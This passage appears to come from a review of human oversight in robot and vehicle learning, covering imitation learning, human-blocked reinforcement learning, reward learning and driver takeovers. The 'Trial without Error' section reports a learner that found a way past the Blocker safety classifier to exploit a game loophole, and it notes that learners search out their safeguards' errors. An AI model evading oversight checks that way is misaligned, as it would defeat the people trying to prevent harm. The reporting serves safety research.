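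Kelly and colleagues tested the method on a two-lane road with stationary cars about 30 metres apart. Cloning, DAgger and HG-DAgger all started with 10,000 examples and generally added 2,000 in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than the other two. DAgger became unstable in later rounds, possibly because of the apparent lag.

The doubt threshold also separated safer situations from more dangerous ones. In simulated tests that began within 8 metres of obstacles in both lanes, the finished policy had 0.6 collisions and 0.6 road departures per kilometre when its initial doubt was below the threshold, compared with 7.5 collisions and 12.1 road departures when it was above.

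The team then used a real car, with a safety driver on board and a simulated road and obstacles:

| Method | Collisions | Road departures |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 1 | 6 |
| DAgger | 1 | 1 |
| HG-DAgger | 0 | 0 |

These results cover only about a kilometre of driving per method, and Kelly and colleagues warn that this is too little data for firm conclusions. Even a policy that averaged three collisions per kilometre would have about a 5% chance of driving one kilometre without a collision.

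A car could use the doubt threshold to hand control to a more cautious system, but the team left this for future work. The threshold can't detect when all the networks agree on the same wrong action. HG-DAgger is unsuitable for tasks in which people can't recognise danger and react in time.

### Learning a reward from demonstrations

A policy that copies a person's path around one parked car may be useless if the next car is somewhere else. Inverse reinforcement learning instead estimates the reward that explains the person's choices, and the machine then learns or plans actions to maximise it.

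A driver might be able to pass a parked car at 0.5 metres in 10 seconds or at 1.5 metres in 12 seconds. If the driver chooses the wider path, the extra metre is apparently worth at least 2 seconds to them. If the same driver refuses to spend 5 seconds on an extra metre in a similar situation, its value is between 2 and 5 seconds. Further choices narrow the range, and the software can then plan a path around a car it hasn't encountered before. But the driver may have chosen the wider path to avoid a pothole. If the software leaves potholes out of the reward, it will overestimate how much the driver values distance.

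*Collaborative Intelligence for Safety-Critical Industries* describes a robot that learned from an expert's demonstrations how stiffly to hold its arm during tasks with a lot of contact. A network learned to distinguish the robot's behaviour from the expert's, and the robot received a higher reward when the two were harder to tell apart. In tests that included a real industrial robot, what it learned transferred better than what the comparison methods produced.

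In another method from the review, the expert provides important subgoals and demonstrates only the parts of the task that are difficult for the machine. This method needed fewer demonstrations than the alternatives, but it was tested on a simple grid and a parking task, which are much easier than most industrial work.

### Learning the timing of a joint task

A robot that hands a part to someone also has to get the timing right. A hidden semi-Markov model is like the hidden Markov models used to predict lane changes, but it also stores how long each state usually lasts. In a handover, the states are phases of the movement, such as reaching, holding and releasing.

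In one experiment in the review, researchers recorded the positions of a robot and a person's hand during a handover and transport task at three speeds. The robot then adapted well to the person's pace, as the duration of its movement correlated strongly with the movement of the hand. When the person was unsure what to do, the robot moved on to show the next step. This could help a beginner, but an experienced worker may hesitate because something is wrong, so the robot still needs its usual limits on distance or force.

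For an assembly task, another system stretched and compressed repeated demonstrations until their timing matched. It then calculated a smooth path and the force to expect at each point. The robot used less force than the people who taught it, partly because the calculation smoothed out their movements and partly because its controller yielded on contact.

### Large robot policies and human corrections

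Many robot developers now start with a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes such a model from the company Physical Intelligence. The team first trained it with tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many kinds of robot, then improved it for individual tasks with further demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and, for some tasks, human corrections.

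People mark each attempt as a success or failure. A second network learns to predict how many steps remain until success, with a large penalty for failure. The software uses these predictions to label each action "positive" if it led to enough progress and "negative" otherwise. The policy learns from both kinds of action, with the label as an extra input. When the robot works, the software sets the label to "positive" so that the policy produces actions like those labeled "positive" in training.

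Each of the two rounds of cardboard box assembly included 600 autonomous attempts and 360 with human interventions. If every attempt took ten minutes, the time limit in the evaluation, one round would need 160 hours of robot time. The final policy folded and labelled boxes successfully about 90% of the time and completed twice as many per hour as before. The team also had a robot make espresso for 13 hours without stopping.

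It isn't clear how much of this improvement came from the corrections. In a separate test with a single T-shirt, the policy reached 97% success after two rounds without corrections. Amin and colleagues say corrections mainly fix large mistakes and don't improve subtler qualities such as speed.

*DreamVLA* (2026) compares corrections with ordinary demonstrations more directly. A simulated humanoid robot was trained either with three rounds of DAgger or with the same total number of successful demonstrations without corrections. Success rates on four tasks were 54%, 60%, 69% and 18% with DAgger, and 0%, 54%, 57% and 0% without it. With 100 attempts per task, the two smaller differences could be due to chance, but the other two are far too large. This is good evidence that the choice of examples matters as well as their number, although it doesn't test how well people make corrections on a real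 robot.

AgiBot, another robotics company, collects corrections from many robots at once. In *SOP* (2026), robots send their attempts and any human interventions to a central computer, which returns updated policies, typically within seconds or tens of seconds. AgiBot reports that useful improvement takes hours instead of days, and that robots folded laundry and assembled boxes for over 36 hours without getting worse. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) improves policies across 96 robots without additional demonstrations or corrections, although people may still provide the data for the first policy.

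Most of these results come from the developers themselves. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) notes that nobody has independently reproduced Physical Intelligence's earlier results in homes. Industrial work can also be harder. In disassembly, according to *PACER* (2026), robots have to handle varied products with few demonstrations to learn from, and real tests are expensive.

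### A packaging task at Siemens

Siemens reports a less successful trial in *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026). At its factory in Erlangen, Germany, two robot arms had to put a transparent bag of accessories into a box that already contained a product. Everything had to lie flat enough for the box to close.

People controlled the arms through a virtual-reality headset's tracking system. After about 900 practice recordings in a laboratory, they recorded 2,535 more in the factory, about ten hours in total. They started with neatly arranged bags and gradually made the task more realistic. The engineers removed faulty recordings, less than 5% of the total, and required 70% success before each new round.

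The final success rate still fell short of expectations. Siemens doesn't report the rate, but the breakdown of failures implies that at least 13 of 30 attempts failed in each of the two unrestricted trials, so the policy succeeded at most about 57% of the time. In 65% of the failures, some of the contents remained on top of the product. In 23%, the robot picked up more than one bag.

Many failures happened because the cameras had a poor view, which more demonstrations alone wouldn't fix. To record recoveries, operators deliberately moved the robot into a bad position and then showed how to get out of it, but the policy may get into different kinds of trouble. Siemens recommends letting the policy run and having a person take over when it fails, much as HG-DAgger does.

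### Inconsistent demonstrators

Learning from demonstration often assumes that the person is an expert and responds consistently. *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics based on Simulations* (2022) points out that people also act on memory, so they may respond differently when the same situation comes up again. If some drivers pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, a policy that averages their actions can steer straight into it, as can happen when steering commands are blended. Newer policies can represent several options, but they still need enough good examples of each.

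At Siemens, operators found it hard to shake a bag or curl it into the box the same way each time. The engineers replaced these movements with simpler ones, which made recording much faster and reduced errors. The best demonstration for a machine may therefore differ from how a skilled worker normally does the job. Delays in the controls also lead operators to overcorrect.

Corrections can be inconsistent too. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that even experts can't guarantee the quality of their corrections, yet the software labels every correction as positive. *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026) also labels every action under human control as positive, and it turns each intervention into two examples. The robot's initial actions count as a success when followed by the person's correction, and as a failure when followed by the robot's abandoned attempt. If someone intervenes unnecessarily, the software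 may therefore learn to avoid an action that would have worked.

If 5% of the 360 box-assembly attempts with interventions contained a bad correction, the policy would learn a mistake as good practice from 18 attempts in each round. Blind checks of a random sample, like those for labels, could reveal some of these mistakes. *Collaborative Intelligence for Safety-Critical Industries* also recommends scoring the quality of demonstrations and looking for unusual ones. Engineers shouldn't delete unusual demonstrations automatically, because one may be the only example of a rare emergency.

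### What certification would need

A learned policy can be dangerous in situations that its demonstrations didn't cover, even if no part of the system fails. For cars, ISO 26262 covers functional safety, while ISO 21448 also applies to hazards caused by the limits of machine learning. A manufacturer would need to define where the policy may operate and show that its demonstrations and tests cover those conditions, including recovery from errors.

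Testing a policy enough to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 independent attempts without a failure, or 500 hours at ten minutes each. An updated policy may behave differently, so the old results don't automatically apply to it. This is a serious problem for a system like AgiBot's, which can change the policy between attempts. Manufacturers could keep the certified version fixed and test updates separately before releasing them.

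The EU's Machinery Regulation requires machines with self-evolving behaviour to communicate their planned actions to operators in an understandable way. Physical Intelligence's model already produces a short description of its next subtask, such as picking up a cup. These descriptions could help meet the requirement, but a manufacturer would have to show that the robot's movements match them.

For a factory robot, engineers can again focus the safety case on a separate controller that limits speed, distance and force. This is harder for a car, because stopping or refusing to turn can itself cause a crash.

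## Human intervention while a machine learns by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a machine normally learns that an action is disastrous by taking it. A car may learn from a large penalty to avoid hitting pedestrians, but only after it has hit one.

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) proposed that a person should block catastrophic actions during training. An action is catastrophic if the person overseeing the training considers it unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. For a car learning to drive, hitting someone would be catastrophic, while driving too slowly would be an acceptable mistake.

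### Blocking an action before it happens

In this scheme, a person sees the current situation and the action the learner proposes. If the action would be catastrophic, the person replaces it with a safe one. The learner receives a penalty for proposing it, and so learns to avoid such actions without carrying them out.

The software stores each situation, the proposed action and whether the person blocked it. Engineers use these records to train a classifier, called the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions. Once the Blocker does well on records it wasn't trained on, the person stops watching and the Blocker checks every action. Because a missed catastrophe is much worse than an unnecessary block, the engineers start with a threshold so low that the Blocker stops many harmless actions. They then raise it until the learner can make progress.

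As with HG-DAgger, the task must be slow enough for a person to react. A safe action must also be available at the last moment. A driver can brake for a pedestrian, but may have no good options after entering an icy bend too fast. Saunders and colleagues tested only catastrophes that a last-moment action could prevent.

### Three Atari games

The team used video games and chose which events to treat as catastrophes: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. Two of the researchers oversaw the first 4.5 hours of training with the games slowed down. The Blocker then took over for 12 to 24 hours at normal speed.

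The learner caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game without oversight. Oversight prevented all of them in Pong and Space Invaders. In Road Runner, it cut the death rate 50-fold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, which is still about 100 deaths per million frames.

For comparison, other learners received the penalty after the first phase, but nothing blocked their actions. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything they could win in a game, yet they never completely stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, the reason was probably catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses earlier learning while training on new data. A learner that stays away from the bottom of the screen gets no new examples of the penalty for going there. Even after one learner had mastered Pong, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 30%.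 It stopped choosing such actions only when the researchers switched off both further learning and the random element in its choices.

### A gap in the classifier

A loophole in the game Road Runner let the learner score more points by dying at the right moment on the first level and repeating part of it than it could on the second level. An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this. After 16 million frames, the learner found another way. It moved along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote, the character that chases it. The death rate rose almost to the level without oversight. The Blocker probably failed because this position looked unlike its training images.

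The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 training frames. The retrained Blocker let through a twentieth as many deaths per frame. But a learner that tries millions of actions is effectively searching for the Blocker's errors, and it will keep exploiting any that raise its score.

The Pong Blocker was much more robust. It stopped every catastrophe by several other learners, including one trained to seek catastrophes. However, the rule in Pong depends only on the paddle's height, so engineers could write it by hand. A classifier is most useful for dangers that are hard to describe, and the Blocker was least reliable on those.

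### The cost of watching and the risk that remains

Saunders and colleagues estimate the time a person must spend watching as

C = t · ρ · N

where *t* is the time per action, ρ is the number of actions for each catastrophic one, and *N* is the number of catastrophic examples that the classifier needs. In Pong, these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which gives about 4.4 hours. Once the learner avoided catastrophes, ρ rose to about 100,000. Training the Blocker on such a learner from the start would take 110 days without a break, or about 330 eight-hour shifts. A more careful learner therefore makes its own safeguard more expensive to train, for the same reason that rare defects are expensive to label.

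They estimate at least a year for Montezuma's Revenge, a game where the learner could take 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with dangerous ledges. They conclude that their version of the method wouldn't scale to more complex environments. Among other improvements, they suggest calling the person only in unfamiliar situations and using learners that seek out catastrophes early, possibly in a simulation.

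People also miss unsafe actions. Suppose a learner proposes one million actions and 0.1% of them are unsafe. Watching them all takes 222 hours at 0.8 seconds per action, and a person who catches 99% of the 1,000 unsafe actions still lets 10 through. The table shows how accurate the person would have to be, assuming misses are independent.

| Unsafe actions caught | Expected number missed | Chance of missing none |
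|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10 | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.99% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 99.999% | 0.01 | 99% |

A second safeguard that independently stopped 90% of the 10 missed actions would let only 1 through. A classifier trained on the same person's decisions isn't independent, because those 10 actions are labeled safe in its training data.

### Learning to drive with a supervisor

A car may make ten driving decisions a second, far too many for a person to approve one by one. In newer methods, a driver watches and takes over when necessary, as in HG-DAgger. *From Learning to Mastery* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses such takeovers for reinforcement learning. The software assigns a value of 1 to the driver's action and −1 to the action it replaced, with no other reward. It passes these values back to earlier moments, so actions that tend to lead to a takeover also get a low value.

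They first tested the method in a simulator. The safety cost in the table is roughly the number of collisions during training.

| Method | Training steps | Safety cost | Test drives completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without a supervisor | 1,000,000 | 7,440 | 77% |
| HG-DAgger | 50,000 | 56 | 30% |
| Li and colleagues | 50,000 | 32 | 83% |
| Person driving | 50,000 | 23 | 97% |

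Supervision seems to make training over 200 times safer, but the unsupervised learner also took 20 times as many steps. Per step, supervised training was about 12 times safer. This is still a large improvement, and close to the safety of a person driving alone, but it required a lot of help. The person controlled the car for about 30% of the steps.

The team then trained a real vehicle on the campus of Tianjin University for 100,000 steps, or a little under three hours at ten steps a second. Takeovers became less frequent at first, then rose at around 50,000 steps, when the vehicle encountered pedestrians, cyclists and other traffic. By 80,000 steps it could complete the route by itself, and it later managed a second route. The vehicle learned very quickly, but Li and colleagues describe successful drives and give no failure rate over many trips.

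*Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) penalises the learner for both safety violations and human takeovers, and trains it more often on these moments. Its tests all took place in two driving simulators.

### Automating the interventions

With robot arms, people often intervene because the robot is stuck, even though nothing dangerous is happening. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, built a module that takes over most of this work. It estimates how close the robot is to finishing, on a scale where 1 means success, and compares recent progress with the progress it expects. In simplified form, its intervention score is

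R = (1 − V) · (sum of recent shortfalls in progress)

where *V* is the current estimate. Suppose the module expects a gain of 0.02 per step, but the robot makes no progress for five steps. The shortfall is 0.1, so the score is 0.06 if V is 0.4 and only 0.01 if V is 0.9. When the score is high enough, the module finds a similar failure in its memory and steers the robot towards a state from which it can continue.

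Across five tasks, including folding a towel and inserting a memory module, the module reduced the share of training steps under human control from 34.3% to 14.6%. The average success rate rose from 81% to 88%, but with only 20 test attempts per task, that difference could be due to chance.

The module saves labour but doesn't replace a safety system, because it responds to lack of progress. A robot moving quickly towards its goal may not trigger it, even if someone's hand is in the way. *UniIntervene++* (2026), which trains a similar module alongside the robot's policy, keeps human takeover as a safety backup.

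Human corrections aren't always better than what the robot was doing. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot on three tasks and tended to step in when it stalled. The researchers estimated that the person's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8–69.9% of corrections. *ROVE* (2026) therefore treats takeovers of humanoid robots as a mixture of good and bad examples. It also cites a study in which a mismatch at takeover caused abrupt jumps in the robot's movements.

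RLIF, a method described in *UniIntervene++*, penalises the behaviour that led to an intervention without assuming that the correction was close to ideal. This is sensible for safety because people can often recognise a dangerous action without knowing the best alternative.

### Human ratings as driving rewards

People can also influence a learner by rating its behaviour. *PORF-DDPG* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2020) combines two rewards for a self-driving vehicle. The first is a fixed formula that penalises jerky steering, the wrong speed, turning the wrong way and collisions. The second comes from a neural network that scores the driving from 0 to 10, using five successive images from a front camera.

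The network first learns from simulated images, with scores calculated from the vehicle's position and direction in its lane. On real roads, a person marks the network's scores as high, normal or low. The program corrects the scores by 5 points in the first round and by smaller steps later, down to 1 point in the fifth, and retrains the network. Rating is easier because the person doesn't have to invent an exact score.

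Chen and colleagues tested this with a small vehicle on a campus. They taught it to keep to the right on single-lane roads, as an example of a personal preference. The policy learned in the simulator worked on roads similar to the simulated ones, but on two narrower stretches a person had to stop the vehicle just before it hit the edge of the road. After four rounds of real-world training, the vehicle completed all four stretches.

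The network may reward driving that only looks safe. A front camera doesn't show a car approaching from behind, and a smooth ride can get a good score even when the vehicle passes too close to a cyclist. People may also give low ratings to necessary but unpleasant actions. Suppose hard braking lowers the rating by 2 points and a collision lowers it by 1,000. If braking prevents a collision once in 1,000 times, it avoids an average loss of only 1 point, so the policy learns not to brake.

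Later work tries to separate safety from style. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving* (2025) fixes the core driving reward and lets users weight only speed, efficiency, aggressiveness and comfort. *Drive My Way* (2026) derives the weights for safety, efficiency and comfort from the user's instructions and the traffic situation, and experts then review them. *Learning Personalized Driving Styles via Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds a training term to preserve the model's original abilities. These are sensible precautions, but a reward for safety isn't a strict limit. If the program adds the rewards together, a large enough gain in style can still outweigh a small loss in safety.

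### Simulation, digital twins and verified limits

A learner's accidents in simulation are harmless, but the simulation can differ from reality, as it did for Chen and colleagues' vehicle on the narrower roads. Saunders and colleagues add that people are especially hard to simulate because they change their behaviour in response to the machine, and that tasks involving people are the most safety-critical.

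A digital twin can reduce this difference by using current data from the real machine, but it leaves out anything its sensors and models miss, such as a ladder someone has just left beside the robot.

Formally verified limits work on the real machine. Engineers prove that certain actions are safe under stated assumptions, and the software prevents all others. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) sorts 47 works into three types. Suppose a robot may approach a person at no more than 0.5 m/s, and the learner wants to move at 1.0 m/s:

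| Type | What happens |
|---|---|
| Action masking | The learner can choose only from speeds up to 0.5 m/s |
| Action replacement | The software substitutes a safe action, such as stopping |
| Action projection | The software changes the speed to the nearest safe value, 0.5 m/s |

Unlike a classifier, such a limit has no unknown error rate as long as its assumptions hold. Some of the proofs require a bound on disturbances. In the earlier distance example, the robot could move at 0.5 m/s when a person was 0.69 metres away, assuming the person walked at 1.6 m/s. Someone running at 3 m/s would cover 0.75 metres before the robot stopped. A speed limit also doesn't prevent dangers that engineers left out of the proof, such as the robot dropping a heavy part.

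A human supervisor can notice a ladder or a badly gripped part, but gets tired and needs time to react. It therefore makes sense to train in simulation first, enforce verified limits on the real machine, and have a person watch for other dangers. If simulation removed 90% of the unsafe proposals in the earlier example, the same supervisor would miss 1 instead of 10. The benefit would probably be smaller in practice, because people find it harder to stay alert for rarer events.

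### Learning after approval

Chen and colleagues intended owners to keep training their cars after delivery. In their tests, further training generally improved the reward but occasionally reduced it on particular stretches of road. An owner who improves a car's driving on the way to work could therefore make it worse elsewhere, and the car would no longer drive as it did when regulators tested it.

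A safeguard can also become less reliable when the learner's behaviour changes, even if the safeguard stays the same. The early Road Runner Blocker had a low failure rate until this happened, so it might have passed an approval test during the first few million frames. Engineers need to retest the safeguard whenever the learner's policy changes substantially, and the tests need to include learners designed to find its weaknesses.

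Stopping all learning before approval avoids these problems, but the machine then can't adapt to new roads or worn parts. An alternative is to approve fixed limits and let the policy change only within them. The EU's AI Act allows for this, in addition to the Machinery Regulation's rules on self-evolving machines. Changes to a high-risk system don't count as a substantial modification that requires a new assessment if the provider specified them in advance and the initial assessment covered them.

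Each update should pass the same safety tests as the original policy, and engineers should be able to restore the previous version quickly. Fewer takeovers after an update are weak evidence of improvement, because drivers also intervene less when they stop paying attention.

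## Supervising automation and taking over from it

Many machines still need a supervisor after they finish learning. The supervisor watches the machine and takes control if it fails or encounters a situation it can't handle. Engineers call this transfer of control a takeover.

Suppose a car is driving itself along a motorway and comes to roadworks that its software doesn't recognise. The driver has to get through five steps:

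| Step | What the driver needs | What takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A warning or a view of the road | Without a warning, the driver may not look up at all |
| Understand | The positions and speeds of other cars, and what the automation is still doing | Looking around after reading or using a phone |
| Decide | The options, such as braking or changing lane | Checking whether the next lane is free |
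| Act | Hands on the wheel and feet at the pedals | Putting down whatever they were holding |
| Stabilise | The feel of how the car responds | Correcting the first movements until the car runs steadily |

Someone who has been driving already has most of this information, but a supervisor may have to gather it in a few seconds, which is a large part of the out-of-the-loop problem. The steps overlap, since people often grab the wheel before they understand what is wrong.

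### Who has to watch

SAE International, which publishes engineering standards, defines six levels of driving automation:

| Level | Who drives | Who watches the road |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The person | The person |
| 1 | The person, with help on either steering or speed | The person |
| 2 | The car steers and controls its speed | The person, at all times |
| 3 | The car, under certain conditions | The car, but the person must take over on request |
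| 4 | The car, under certain conditions | The car, which can reach a safe state without help |
| 5 | The car, everywhere | The car |

At level 2, the driver has to notice problems. At level 3, the driver may read or watch a film, and the car has to detect problems and alert the driver in time to take over.

Railways classify automation by grade. At grade 1, a driver runs the train and a protection system can stop it. At grade 2, the train drives itself between stations, while a driver in the cab watches the track and deals with faults. Grade 3 needs only an attendant on board, and grade 4 needs no staff on the train. Much like the driver of a car with level 2 automation, a grade 2 train driver spends long periods watching and gets little practice at braking by hand.

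### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automation can make the operator's job harder. Designers who consider people unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator "an arbitrary collection of tasks" that they couldn't automate. The operator must also check that the automation works, even though the company installed it because it does the job better than the operator.

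Most of her examples come from process plants. A practised operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly with a few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct repeatedly. Skills fade without use, so an expert who has only monitored the plant for years may control it like a beginner. Such an operator also can't easily tell whether the process is misbehaving or their own last action was wrong. Something has usually gone wrong when a takeover is needed, so taking over requires more skill than normal operation.

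Operators also need to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge noted that people who controlled plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that time. She also cited laboratory research showing that even highly motivated people can keep their attention on a display for only about half an hour when little happens on it. Making them write down the readings doesn't help much, because people can copy numbers without thinking about them.

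Newer work gives some support to the claim about vigilance. Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, cite a 40-minute experiment in which drivers pressed a button when they detected a hazard. Drivers' performance did not differ significantly overall between manual and Level 2 driving, but it declined more over time with automation. Pressing a button is a poor substitute for braking, though, so the experiment is weak evidence of how many crashes would follow.

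Bainbridge's last irony is that operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they rarely get to practice taking over. If a car needs help once in 10,000 hours and its owner uses the automation for 400 hours a year, the owner would have to take over once in 25 years on average.

### How long a takeover takes

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest collection of takeover experiments. It combines 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all in simulators. Takeover time runs from a warning or critical event until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button.

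The average was 2.72 seconds. At 130 km/h, a car covers about 36 metres a second, so it would travel 98 metres before the driver did anything. The averages for different groups of drivers ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Comparisons within studies show some of the reasons:

| Condition | Change in average time | Change in distance at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s | +48 m |
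| Doing a visual task with the hands free | +0.29 s | +10 m |
| Having the eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s | +43 m |
| Getting a takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s | −21 m |
| Getting a sound or vibration instead of only a visual warning | −1.41 s | −51 m |
| Taking over for the second time | −1.00 s | −36 m |

The figures for closed eyes and for the type of warning each come from five or fewer studies. The effect of repetition is a problem for the whole field, because many experiments let people practise takeovers, whereas a real driver may face the first one after months of uneventful trips.

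*Modeling take-over performance in level 3 conditionally automated vehicles* (2018) analyzed 753 simulated takeovers and found that drivers' other tasks explained little of the variation in performance. The time available, the traffic and repetition mattered much more. However, Zhang and colleagues point out that the experiments all used the same scene, with two crashed vehicles blocking the lane. Their own finding on handheld devices covers more kinds of situation and is probably the better guide.

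Drivers who had more time to respond took 1.35 seconds longer on average. The measured time therefore depends partly on how urgently drivers felt they had to act, and a slow response to an early warning may be safe.

A car that allows only the average takeover time would give many drivers too little time. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, warn that individuals may take much longer than the averages and that collisions are outliers. Suppose drivers take 2.7 seconds on average to take over, with a standard deviation of 1 second, and the times follow a log-normal distribution, which has the long upper tail typical of human reactions. One driver in 100 would then need more than 5.8 seconds, or 210 metres at 130 km/h.

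A fast takeover can also be a poor one. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time*, which covers 51 studies, found that shorter times went with harder braking and steering, less steady lane keeping and moderately more crashes. A dangerous situation can produce both quick reactions and crashes, so this doesn't show that reacting quickly causes crashes. The two meta-analyses also differ on urgency. Zhang and colleagues associate it with shorter takeover times, while the other review associates urgent requests with times 36.7% longer, so designers shouldn't rely on urgent-sounding warnings to make up for late ones.

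### Regaining stable control

After drivers take the wheel back from automation, they need time to steer steadily. Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, measured how steadily 37 drivers kept their lane in a simulator after the automation switched off. It switched off every six minutes in one drive, and in another when the driver had looked away from the road for at least 10 seconds. Drivers took about 35–40 seconds to stabilise their steering in both cases, although they steered more steadily after the predictable handovers. At 130 km/h, a car travels 1.3 to 1.4 kilometres in that time.

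In *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving*, Pipkorn (2022) studied takeovers in real cars. A hidden driver in the back seat controlled the car so that participants believed it was driving itself. On public roads, all 30 participants switched off the automation within 10 seconds of a request to take over. But for up to 15 seconds after the request, in which a car travels about 540 metres at 130 km/h, they paid less attention to the road ahead than in manual driving. In 72% of cases they first looked at the instrument panel, where the request appeared. Some switched off the automation without having looked at the road.

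The results were more encouraging on a test track, where 17 participants took over shortly before driving through simulated roadworks. Nobody hit a cone, and they drove about as well as in manual mode. The 35–40 seconds in the simulator therefore shouldn't be taken to mean that drivers can't control the car for that long, but they do make a handover just before a sharp bend or a busy junction a bad idea.

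### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) tested how 106 drivers supervised automation on a track. Participants followed another car for 30 minutes using a highly reliable assistance system. The car ahead then changed lane, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag that the participant had to avoid. Of 76 drivers, 21 (28%) hit the object while looking at it. With a sample of this size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 38%.

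The researchers had explained the system's limits and the driver's responsibility, and reminders had kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel. In interviews, the drivers who crashed said they had expected the car to deal with the object. Pipkorn's later analysis found that all drivers but one looked surprised when the object appeared. Requiring hands on the wheel didn't make drivers steer earlier, and all those who crashed had high trust in the automation. They had noticed the object but hadn't understood that they had to act.

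Pipkorn repeated the scene with a system that asked drivers to take control 9 or 18 seconds before they would reach the object. Nobody crashed, even though the drivers had been free to do other things until then. The request gave them time to prepare and made it clear that the car would no longer handle the obstacle. All the participants in Pipkorn's studies worked for Volvo, though not on automated driving, so the exact rates may differ for other drivers.

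Drivers who are likely to crash may show warning signs earlier. *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (2019) looked for such signs in the behaviour of 54 of the track participants over their complete drives. A car could use these signs to switch off assistance for some drivers, but an algorithm based on 54 people in one scenario would first need tests on many others.

Lee and colleagues looked at more ordinary hazards. In their simulator, 48 people drove through a town at 30 mph, either manually or with a hands-off level 2 system. Pedestrians walked towards the road and oncoming cars prepared to turn across it. In manual driving, most participants reacted before the pedestrians and cars became real hazards, but with automation they tended to react afterwards. They knew the car couldn't respond to any hazard, but they had instructions to keep the automation on as much as possible, which may have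 made them wait longer.

### Air France 447 and the Tempe crash

On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed sensors of an Air France Airbus over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched off. The French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, found that the pilots noticed this at once and that one of them took the controls within seconds. The takeover was excellent by the measure used in the car experiments.

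The pilot pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning that its wings no longer produced enough lift. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the crew never identified the stall. The correct response was to lower the nose. However, the warning stopped at very low measured speeds and could start again when the nose came down, which may have made the correct response seem wrong. The copilots had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed readings. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot switched off, killing all 228 people on board.

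On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. The operator supervising the car had been looking at her phone and looked up about a second before the crash, too late to prevent it.

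At roughly 70 km/h, a car travels about 109 metres in 5.6 seconds. A driver who reacted in 1.5 seconds and braked at 8 m/s² would need about 53 metres to stop. In the dark, a person might have seen the pedestrian later than the sensors did, but the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

Uber had made this supervision harder by reducing the crew from two operators to one, rarely checking recordings of operators' behaviour, and disabling Volvo's automatic emergency braking while its own software was driving. That software also waited a second after detecting an emergency before braking hard. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment. According to The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person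 in this position a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame when a whole system fails.

### Practice, checks and earlier warnings

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or giving them regular practice in a simulator. The Straits Times notes that airlines encourage pilots to hand-fly occasionally and train them in how their automation can fail. Such practice has to match the emergencies it prepares people for. Landing by hand in good weather wouldn't have taught the Air France crew how their aircraft handled in thin air with false speed readings. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies for extreme situations instead of specific responses.

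Attention checks can keep people looking at the road. In a study by Merat and colleagues, the automation switched off when drivers looked away, and about half of the drivers learned to avoid this by the third time. But many cars check only whether the driver applies some force to the wheel. In interviews for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, one Tesla user described forgetting to nudge the wheel while listening to music or talking on the phone, until the system beeped and shut off. Another said it was hard to show that their hands were on the wheel without accidentally switching off the automation.

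Keeping their hands on the wheel may still help drivers respond to some failures. Lee and colleagues cite a study in which drivers reacted faster to unannounced failures with their hands on the wheel than off it. A driver holding the wheel can feel the car steering the wrong way, but feels nothing unusual when the car continues towards an obstacle. This may be why the hands-on rule made no difference in Volvo's test.

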